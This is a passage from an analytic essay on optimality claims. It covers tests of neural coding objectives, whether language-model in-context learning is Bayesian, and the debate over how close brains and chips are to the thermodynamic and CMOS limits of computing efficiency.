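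Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what most modellers believe. Modellers calculate an ideal solution to help them understand behaviour, without having to claim that minds are optimal. Experiments can refute a particular model but not the whole framework. Griffiths and his colleagues also objected that Bowers and Davis had not compared the framework with specific alternatives.

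This is a reasonable defence of a research method, much like Maynard Smith's defence of optimality models. But a forecast depends on the empirical claim that minds are close to the best possible. That claim is hard to refute because, as Kim points out, a neuroscientist can always say that nobody has thought of the right objective yet.

### Choosing a loss for a neuron

*Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) shows how strongly the best code depends on the loss. Suppose a pair of neurons encodes two features of a scene, such as the speed and direction of an object. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about each feature, as a standard deviation, under three possible codes.

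| Code | Uncertainty about each feature | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Minimising the product is equivalent to maximising information. Code 1 has the smallest product, even though it carries no information about the second feature. Each of the other codes is best on one of the other measures.

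In 1981 Simon Laughlin studied neurons in the blowfly's visual system that respond to contrast. A cell with a limited range of responses transmits the most information when it uses each response level equally often. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the ideal response curve and found that the cells came close to it. Neuroscientists took this as evidence that the cells maximise the information they transmit.

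Park and Pillow found a better fit by assuming that the cells minimise the average square root of the error. Across ten data points, the typical gap between prediction and measurement fell from 0.051 to 0.015. The better fit isn't impressive on its own, because they tried several powers of the error and the information-maximising code is a limiting case of the same family. But they also cite Schaffner and colleagues, who derived the same loss without using Laughlin's data, by asking what would bring the most reward to an animal making repeated choices.

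Park and Pillow also analysed H1, the fly neuron that Bialek used as an example of near-optimal performance. The experimenters had shown the fly random movements with a bell-shaped distribution of speeds. With that distribution as the prior, H1's responses fitted best if the loss was the error raised to the power 5.75. With a prior that made extreme speeds more common, as they are in natural flight, the best power was 8.5. The second combination of prior and loss fitted the response curve better, but both predicted almost identical distributions of spike counts, with probabilities differing by at most 0.008. Park and Pillow don't claim to have found the neuron's true objective.

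### Tests of neural optimality

Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues proposed a statistical test in 2021. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide explains the need for one: when a theory has many parameters and several equally good solutions, it is hard to judge whether its predictions are close to the data. The test starts with a utility function U(θ), the performance of a neuron with parameters θ. It then uses a family of priors,

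P(θ) ∝ e^(βU(θ)).

When β is zero, all parameter settings are equally likely, as if nothing had optimised the neuron. As β increases, probability concentrates on the best settings. Researchers estimate β from recordings and check whether they can rule out zero.

Suppose that 10% of settings have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. Biologists examine five independent neurons and find good settings in three. Without any optimisation, the chance of finding at least three would be below 1%, so they can reject that hypothesis. They can also reject full optimisation, which would have produced good settings in all five. The best estimate of β is about 2.6, at which 60% of neurons have good settings. The test can therefore distinguish Orzack and Sober's claim that selection played some role from their claim that selection is enough.

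The test can't distinguish optimized neurons from random ones if good settings are common. If 90% of settings were good, five neurons with random settings would all be good 59% of the time. A forecaster also can't use β to measure how much room for improvement is left, since a neuron could beat 99.9% of the possible settings and still perform only half as well as the best one. The result also depends on the utility function the researchers chose.

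Some researchers try to infer the objective from the data instead. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (Banga and Sager, 2024) compares this to watching a car's position and speed to work out whether the driver is trying to save time or energy. A fair test of an inferred objective is to check whether it predicts what happens when conditions change.

Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, worked out how a neuron's adaptation to new stimuli could show what it is optimised for. Different objectives imply different relations between how common a stimulus is and how sensitive the neuron should be to small changes in it. If the objective doesn't penalise activity, a neuron that maximises information should have a sensitivity proportional to the stimulus's frequency. Their formula implies that a neuron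 that minimises squared error should have a sensitivity proportional to the cube root of the frequency. If experimenters make one stimulus eight times as common as another, the neuron should become eight times as sensitive to the more common one if it maximises information, and twice as sensitive if it minimises squared error.

Activity does have costs, and Rast and Drugowitsch suggest a way to measure them separately from the neuron's objective. If all stimuli are equally common and activity costs nothing, the neuron should be equally sensitive to all of them, whatever its objective. Any difference in sensitivity shows that some cost or limit on activity affects the code. Experimenters could then use the distribution of the neuron's responses as the next distribution of stimuli, let the neuron adapt, and repeat until the two distributions match. At that point the objective no longer affects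 the code, so the code reveals the cost. The method assumes that the neuron adapts quickly and that its code is optimal for something. Rast and Drugowitsch tried the fitting step only on simulated data.

They regard H1 as evidence for maximising information. When experimenters changed the spread of the speeds, the neuron rescaled its response curve and kept the same distribution of activity. But changing the spread can't show whether the neuron maximises information or minimises one of the losses that Park and Pillow considered. If every speed doubles and the neuron stretches its curve to match, every error doubles too. A loss equal to the error raised to the power p is multiplied by 2^p for every code, so the code that was best before is still best after stretching. To distinguish these goals, experimenters would need to change the shape of the distribution of speeds, perhaps by making extreme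 speeds more common while keeping the spread the same.

Natural variation can provide a similar test. *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations* (Młynarski, 2025) reviews studies of retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. There may be about thirty types, and a modeller could make them all look optimal by giving each its own objective. Keeping the objective fixed and changing only the conditions is more informative. One theory predicts that a cell should compare each point with a broader surrounding area in dim light, because averaging reduces noise. In 2023 Gupta and colleagues recorded from thousands of ganglion cells and found this pattern. Cells viewing the darker, lower part of the scene had broad, shallow surrounds, and cells viewing the brighter, upper part had sharp ones, with a rapid change at the horizon. This is good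 evidence that the cells are adapted to local conditions, but it doesn't give a factor k.

Researchers can also choose experiments for which rival theories predict different results. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) describes how to choose experiments that show whether sensory neurons encode only the evidence or combine it with a prior. Changing how often each stimulus appears should affect a code that includes the prior more than one that encodes only the evidence.

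Researchers can test whether some decisions are optimal without knowing what evidence the system received. They need only the decisions, the time each took and the correct answers. In *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making*, Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues (2018) consider a system that gathers evidence until it chooses between two hypotheses. They call it optimal if it has the shortest average decision time for a given reliability. Wald devised the optimal procedure, which is to keep a running total of the evidence and stop when it reaches a threshold. Under this procedure, the time taken to reach a particular decision has the same distribution whether the decision is right or wrong, so someone who is consistently slower when wrong isn't optimal in this sense.

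### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model will usually translate it. Many researchers have suggested that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, in which pretraining supplies a prior over possible tasks and the examples update it. If this were exactly true, and the prior matched the tasks people set, no method could make better predictions on average from the same examples.

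Coin flips provide a simple test. Suppose a learner initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. After h heads in n flips, in any order, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads in four flips, for example, it is 4/6, or 2/3.

Suppose the learner imagines the fifth flip before predicting the sixth. It imagines heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is still 2/3. Imagined flips contain no new information, so they shouldn't change the prediction on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it whenever the order of the data doesn't matter.

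Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave a model some data, had it generate more, and repeated this many times to see whether its predictions drifted. They compared the results with the range a Bayesian learner would produce.

| Data | Examples in the prompt | Examples the model generated | Result |
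|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range. GPT-4 was outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5, which departed in other runs |
| Symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | Departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate when the prompt contained more coin flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but came closer to that rate in the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

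That refutes the exact claim, but the test is a poor guide to how much a model could improve. Falck and colleagues recognise that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A model could therefore fail the test on long sequences even if each prediction was nearly perfect. A terrible learner could also pass, because a model that always gives heads a probability of 50%, whatever it has seen, never drifts.

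### How large is the shortfall?

Later studies found that models are often approximately Bayesian. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports another coin-flip experiment, in which models often started with biased expectations but updated them in a broadly Bayesian way. The paper attributes the remaining errors mainly to bad priors.

Blaming the prior could be another way to protect the claim. Researchers can ask for a prediction before showing any flips, but this reveals only the prior's average, not its strength. A Bayesian learner that starts with a 70% probability of heads might hold that view as weakly as if it had seen 10 flips, or as strongly as if it had seen 100. After ten tails in a row, its prediction would fall to 35% in the first case and 64% in the second. The claim is testable only if a single strength must explain all the later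 predictions.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact tests, partly because the order of the examples affects their predictions. They measure how much worse the models predict than a Bayesian learner, as extra loss in bits per prediction. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, and 0.011 bits for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Even someone who knew that a coin was fair would have a loss of one bit per flip, so for such a coin both models were within about 2% of the best possible loss.

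The same figures look much worse when measured by the number of examples needed. After n flips, an ideal learner's remaining uncertainty about the coin adds roughly 0.72/n bits to its loss per flip, or 0.0028 bits when n is 256. Adding the larger model's extra loss gives 0.0138 bits, which an ideal learner would reach after about 52 flips. For the smaller model, the equivalent is about 32 flips. On this rough calculation, the models needed five to eight times as many examples as an ideal learner to predict equally well.

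The shortfall also varied between tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B continued a list of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, its extra loss was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. With two input numbers instead of one, the extra loss was still 0.32 bits after 100 examples.

Chlon and colleagues also considered a rival hypothesis, that a model gives each symbol a probability equal to its frequency so far. This rule gives a symbol that hasn't appeared yet a probability of zero, whereas a Bayesian learner gives it some probability. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there were few examples. With many examples, the two rules give nearly the same predictions, so the comparison can't distinguish them. They also tried a version of the rival rule that adds one to every count. But after h heads in n coin flips, this version gives heads a probability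 of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is the Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior. Comparing the models with it therefore tests which prior fits better, not whether the models are Bayesian.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coin flips. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. On average, its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Most of the drift disappeared when they started with five answers the model had given independently. This suggests that the violations Falck and colleagues found may be temporary in some settings. However, stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and a model can also settle on the wrong answer.

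Researchers can calculate what an ideal learner would predict about coin flips or noisy lines, because they generated the data and know the rules. But nobody knows the right prior for translation, programming or research, so nobody can calculate the ideal predictions or how far a model falls short of them.

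## How close are brains and computer chips to the physical limits of computing?

Energy use is easier to compare with an ideal than learning is, because physicists can calculate the minimum energy that some steps in a computation require. Forecasters have used such calculations to argue both that brains and chips have almost no room left to improve and that they have a great deal.

### Landauer's limit

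In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy cost of erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, each equally likely, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

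Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In a brain at 310 kelvin, the minimum energy per bit is about 3% higher.

The limit applies only to erasing bits. A circuit that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses information, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. If it also keeps one of the original numbers, it can recover the other by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. In reversible computing, every step preserves enough information to undo it. To stop intermediate results from filling up the memory, the machine can copy the final answer and then run its steps backwards. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reports that the extra time and circuitry seem manageable in theory. Building the hardware is much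 harder, because it must also avoid giving off heat in any other way. Michael Frank, a computer scientist who works on the problem, thinks it would take far more precise engineering than today's best devices have.

Ordinary computers need more than kT ln 2 per bit because heat can flip a bit by accident. If an energy barrier E separates the 0 from the 1, the chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the memory is useless. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) reduces the chance to about 2%. A barrier of 1 eV (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is 56 times Landauer's limit, reduces it to about 10⁻¹⁷. Conventional circuits release all of this energy as heat when they reset a bit, although physics would allow a machine to recover most of it.

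### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned of a very sudden takeoff, estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He pointed out that a neuron must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Jacob Cannell thinks this estimate is badly wrong for any computer that people know how to build. He argues that the brain is close to the Pareto frontier of energy, speed and size for conventional computers, meaning irreversible ones with ordinary wires.

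In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell treats each signal that crosses a synapse as an analogue multiplication of the signal by the strength of the connection. An analogue device represents a number by how many charged particles flow. If that count averages N, it fluctuates by about √N, so the device can distinguish roughly √N levels. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which requires about 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and allows 0.1 eV for each, so one multiplication needs at least 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, the whole brain would need at least 0.16 watts. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt.

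He then adds the energy needed to move signals. He models a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to pass a bit to the next. At 1 eV per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At a tenth of the voltage, with error correction, it takes about 10. The brain has roughly a billion metres of fibre. If that fibre carries 10 bits a second on average, signalling needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

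Together these minimums come to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, so on his own figures it uses 5 to 50 times the minimum (the factor k). He concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

Speed trades off against power use, and size against cooling. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. But if the energy per operation is already close to its minimum, running the same circuit a thousand times faster would take 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. Cannell thinks a brain with about a tenth of the radius could still hold all its parts, but it would have to lose the same heat through a hundredth of the surface area. Cooling therefore limits size more than the space needed for the parts does, and a data centre can pump coolant past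 its chips much faster than a heart can pump blood.

He also argues that the brain saves energy by storing each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most often used for AI, keeps most of its data in separate memory. Using Cannell's estimate of the energy needed to send data along wires, moving 10¹⁵ bits three centimetres from memory takes 3 kilojoules. Running a network the size of a brain would mean doing this a hundred times a second, which would take 300 kilowatts.

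In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell applies these figures to Yudkowsky's estimate. Ten watts divided by 10¹⁴ operations a second is 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 eV, per operation. Improving energy efficiency by six orders of magnitude would leave about 1 eV for an operation that he thinks needs 10,000 eV. He concludes that Yudkowsky either was wrong about conventional computers or was describing hypothetical reversible ones, in which case the two agree.

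### Objections and a prize

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objecting among other things that a reliable bit doesn't have to waste 1 eV. In the passage Cannell cited, Michael Frank assumes that the circuit releases all the energy stored in a bit, but he explains later in the paper that a machine could recover part of it. Cannell replied that conventional computers do release all of it.

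DaemonicSigil also objected that nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. Even a digital machine that erased all 16 bits of its two inputs would need only about 0.32 eV at Landauer's limit. This suggests a reading that Cannell did not consider, in which Yudkowsky may have meant the limit for an irreversible digital machine that uses only kT ln 2 per bit erased. The table compares the brain, at 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, with four possible minimums for an 8-bit multiplication. The figure of 512 erasures is for an efficient digital multiplier and comes from research that Carlsmith cites.

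| What each multiplication has to do | Minimum energy in joules | How far the brain falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Erase 10 bits at Landauer's limit | 3.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6.5 OOMs |
| Erase 512 bits at Landauer's limit | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.8 OOMs |
| Erase 512 bits at 1 eV each | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.1 OOMs |
| Move 100,000 charges at 0.1 eV each | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 OOMs |

Yudkowsky's figure is close to the one in the top row and Cannell's is in the bottom row, so they disagree mainly about constraints. None of the rows includes the energy used by wires. Cannell thinks the wires inside a digital multiplier would make it use about as much energy as an analogue one at 8 bits.

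It therefore mattered whether wires need a minimum amount of energy to carry a bit. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and DaemonicSigil gave the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted that light can carry signals with very little loss, but he thought optical parts were too bulky for the short links inside a chip and superconductors too impractical. DaemonicSigil answered that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that future inventors might find something else.

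The dispute led to a prize contest that drew over a hundred technical comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and a commenter called spxtr as the four winners, who received $150 each. One winning entry analysed 100 metres of thick coaxial cable. With a 1-watt input signal, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat but could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The heat loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than 1/150 of Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules.

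Byrnes explained why the tile model fails. On a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole length at almost the same time. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no bits need to be copied or erased along it.

The usual explanation of wire losses is capacitance, the charge a wire takes on per volt. Every change of voltage V on a wire with capacitance C releases ½CV² as heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a typical capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre for the wires in a chip. At 1 volt, the formula gives 100 femtojoules per millimetre, the same as Cannell's figure. The standard formula therefore matches real wires as well as Cannell's model does, although he took the match as a success for his model. The two differ at 0.1 volts, where the formula gives 1 femtojoule per millimetre and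 Cannell's model gives 10.

The contest's organiser once gave a talk presenting Cannell's view but became much more sceptical of it. He described himself as a layman, however, and chose the winners for new and substantial technical arguments, so the awards weren't an expert verdict on the brain. The cable shows that Cannell's minimum for wires isn't a law of physics, but not how to build equally efficient wires a few nanometres wide.

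Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when he means that. He maintained that this narrower claim was enough to argue against a scenario in which an AI running on ordinary GPUs improves itself by many orders of magnitude within days. That is reasonable for a takeoff lasting days, which would leave no time to manufacture a new kind of chip, but if the takeoff lasts years, a forecaster has to consider what engineers could learn to build.

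### How much does the brain compute?

All these comparisons assume that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, each equivalent to one 8-bit multiplication. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

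The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ comes mainly from estimating what it would take to simulate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. This method can go badly wrong if we don't know which details matter. Carlsmith applies it to NVIDIA's V100 GPU, which has about 20 billion transistors running at a billion cycles a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10¹⁴.

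Another method scales up from an artificial system that does part of the brain's job. An image classifier of roughly human accuracy uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ per second at ten pictures a second. If human vision is 100 times more demanding, and classification takes up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, because what the classifier does may not correspond to any meaningful fraction of what the brain does.

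Carlsmith also tried to derive an upper bound from Landauer's limit. A brain that uses 20 watts at 310 kelvin can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If it computed with 8-bit FLOPs that each erased 8 bits, it could perform at most about 10²¹ of them a second. But the brain may not work that way. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in an old bridge that might be made of steel.

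The energy used by the brain's parts gives better evidence for an upper bound on its computing capacity. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. Each molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, supplies about 25 kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP, which would put its capacity at no more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

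Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain. A commenter on the award announcement points out that this is different from how much the brain performs, but forecasters who compare brains with chips often treat the two as the same.

### How much better could chips get?

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present chips. They considered 4-bit operations, which use the least energy, and added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

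E = QN + CLNV².

| Quantity | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, average length of each wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

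The lowest value of N comes from a multiplier with about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at a time. The highest value allows for control circuits and other overheads. The ranges are so wide that the wire term alone could vary more than 500,000-fold.

At the geometric midpoint of every range, the transistors use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use nearly the same, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times and reported a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their mean is lower because in many draws either the transistor energy or the wire energy is large and dominates the total.

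They compared this limit with NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. This leaves room for a 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Cannell's own estimate for GPUs was one to two orders of magnitude.

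The estimate excludes reversible circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. Davidson and colleagues therefore apply it only to the present paradigm and use Landauer's limit for paradigms that might follow. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. They assume 10 to account for intermediate steps. Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put present chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

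That figure assumes a nearly perfect multiplier. Cannell estimates that the brain also performs 10¹³ operations per joule, so the earlier table of multiplications applies to these chips as well. With 512 erasures per operation, the chips' efficiency could improve by 4.8 orders of magnitude, or by 3.1 if each erasure takes 1 eV.

We can check the assumption about present chips against NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026. NVIDIA publishes the chip's peak speeds, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD* gives its power rating as 2.3 kilowatts.

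| Precision | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Improvement left before the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |

At 8-bit precision, the assumed 10¹³ per joule is about 30% too high, which changes the distance to Landauer's limit by only 0.1 orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's figures for a whole 100-megawatt site give a similar result, 7 × 10¹² per joule, but they look optimistic. The site's 40,000 GPUs would use 92 megawatts at their full rating, leaving only 8 megawatts for cooling and everything else.

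At 16 bits, the Rubin GPU performs only about 1.2 times as many operations per joule as the H100. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of GPUs had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, it would have risen about 2.8-fold in the four years between the two chips. NVIDIA designed Rubin mainly for lower precision, so the slowdown may reflect the company's priorities. But 4-bit numbers leave little room to reduce precision further, so future gains will have to come from other improvements.

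To reach its peak speed, a chip must also use each number many times after fetching it from memory. The Rubin GPU can read 19.2 trillion bytes a second from memory. If it used each 8-bit weight for only one multiplication and one addition, it would perform about 17 billion operations per joule, 450 times fewer than its peak. Developers avoid much of this loss by running many copies of a model together, so that the copies share each fetched weight. Cannell's point about memory is therefore strongest for a brain-sized network running alone.

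### Is there room beyond the brain?

Cannell's argument about takeoff depends on how much chips can still improve once they match the brain. The table shows this for Carlsmith's range, assuming a 20-watt brain and 8-bit operations. The CMOS limit at 8 bits is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

| FLOP per second equivalent to a brain | FLOP per joule | Room up to the CMOS limit | Room up to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule |
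|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 OOMs | 7.8 OOMs |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 OOMs | 5.8 OOMs |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | None (the brain is 0.6 OOMs past it) | 3.8 OOMs |

If the 10¹³ estimate is right, the Rubin GPU at peak speed is already about 15 times more efficient than the brain. If 10¹⁷ is right, the brain is more than 600 times more efficient than the GPU, and conventional chips may never catch up. In the middle row, present technology can still improve by a little over one order of magnitude after chips match the brain, which supports a moderate version of Cannell's view. Cannell and Yudkowsky both expressed far more confidence than this range of estimates justifies.

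### Is energy the right currency?

Electricity is a small part of what a GPU costs. Ho and colleagues report that the H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. Running one at 700 watts for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000. Eliminating energy use would therefore cut the total by only about 9%. Energy would matter more if hardware became much cheaper. If the same chip cost $3,000, electricity would be half the total, and further cuts to the chip's price could at most halve that total.

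This is also why some people thought the argument about wires hardly mattered. A comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* describes a server that performs as well as a brain but draws a thousand times the power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which a company would happily pay for a capable researcher.

Energy is a better basis for measuring efficiency when power supply is the bottleneck. A data centre with a 100-megawatt connection can double its output by doubling its operations per joule, however cheap its electricity is. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* makes this case, though NVIDIA has an obvious interest in selling more efficient chips. It also reports that software improvements raised performance per watt by up to five times in a month on one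 model, DeepSeek V4. None of that gain would show up in the chips' peak operations per joule, which hadn't changed.

More power can also make up for a limit on efficiency. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. They think this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow about five orders of magnitude more computation without improving efficiency, although building the power plants and chips would take time. In a software intelligence explosion, neither more energy nor better chips would contribute much.

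### Putting both claims to the test

Ho and colleagues chose a single measure, operations per joule at a stated precision, before they calculated anything. Cannell's claim uses several measures, and each extra one makes it easier to be on the Pareto frontier, as Leike and Hutter's theorem showed in the extreme case. Even if nothing could beat the brain's combination of energy use, speed and size, a much larger machine that used more power could do more research for less money.

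The constraints are also a reason to prefer the chip estimate. Cannell's conclusion is for a machine with 10 watts of power, a 10-centimetre radius and about 10 billion training steps, and none of these limits applies to a data centre. He also assumes 8-bit synapses, although he cites measurements averaging about 5 bits in one region of the brain. Each extra bit of analogue precision requires four times as many charges, so a 5-bit synapse would need 1/64 as much energy as an 8-bit one. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy. That may be true, but the minimum then depends on how many of them there are and whether the brain's tasks require their precision. Ho's constraints apply to nearly every chip on sale, though they could stop applying if engineers made one of the excluded technologies practical.

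A rival explanation of the brain's energy use is that animals are stuck with machinery they inherited from much simpler organisms. Neurons still signal by releasing chemicals, as single cells do. Cannell notes that his figure of 100,000 charges matches estimates of how many ions enter a cell when a typical synapse transmits a signal. The match counts in his favor, but it doesn't show that the task needs so many. If selection has pushed synapses to Cannell's limit, those with one bit less precision should use about a quarter as many ions. The inherited-machinery explanation gives no reason to expect that ratio, so measuring synapses of different sizes could help distinguish the two.

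For chips, the closest thing to a rival hypothesis is that engineering problems or costs will stop progress well before a 200-fold improvement. The small gain at 16 bits between the H100 and Rubin fits this hypothesis, but it could also be the result of NVIDIA choosing to concentrate on 4-bit arithmetic. Future chips designed for the same precision as their predecessors would be better evidence.

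Neither claim has been checked uniformly across cases, and the brain's parts differ enormously in how close they come to the physical limit. Carlsmith cites research showing that cells build proteins using only about ten times Landauer's limit for the computation involved, while a cortical spike, which may carry a single bit, uses over ten billion times the limit. Some of that difference is unavoidable because the spike has to travel to many other cells, but nobody has calculated how much. The overall figure for k is just as uncertain. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, which is an eighth of Cannell's supposed minimum for one synaptic multiplication.

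## Where have limits on algorithms been proved, and what do the proofs rule out?

Testing other designs can show that a system can be improved, but only a calculated limit can show how little it can be improved, because the limit also covers designs that nobody has thought of. Such a limit is the strongest support for a claim of optimality, provided researchers derive it without using the system's own performance. Otherwise they could adjust the limit until the system looked optimal.

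### The "perfect" enzyme

Biology's best-known example is triosephosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps cells break down sugar by converting a small molecule called DHAP into another called GAP, and back. Biochemists call it "the perfect enzyme" (Helliwell, 2021, *Triosephosphate isomerase*) because it works about as fast as molecules can reach it. It also makes the reaction about a billion times faster than a simple base does, but that shows only that it is better than a poor catalyst.

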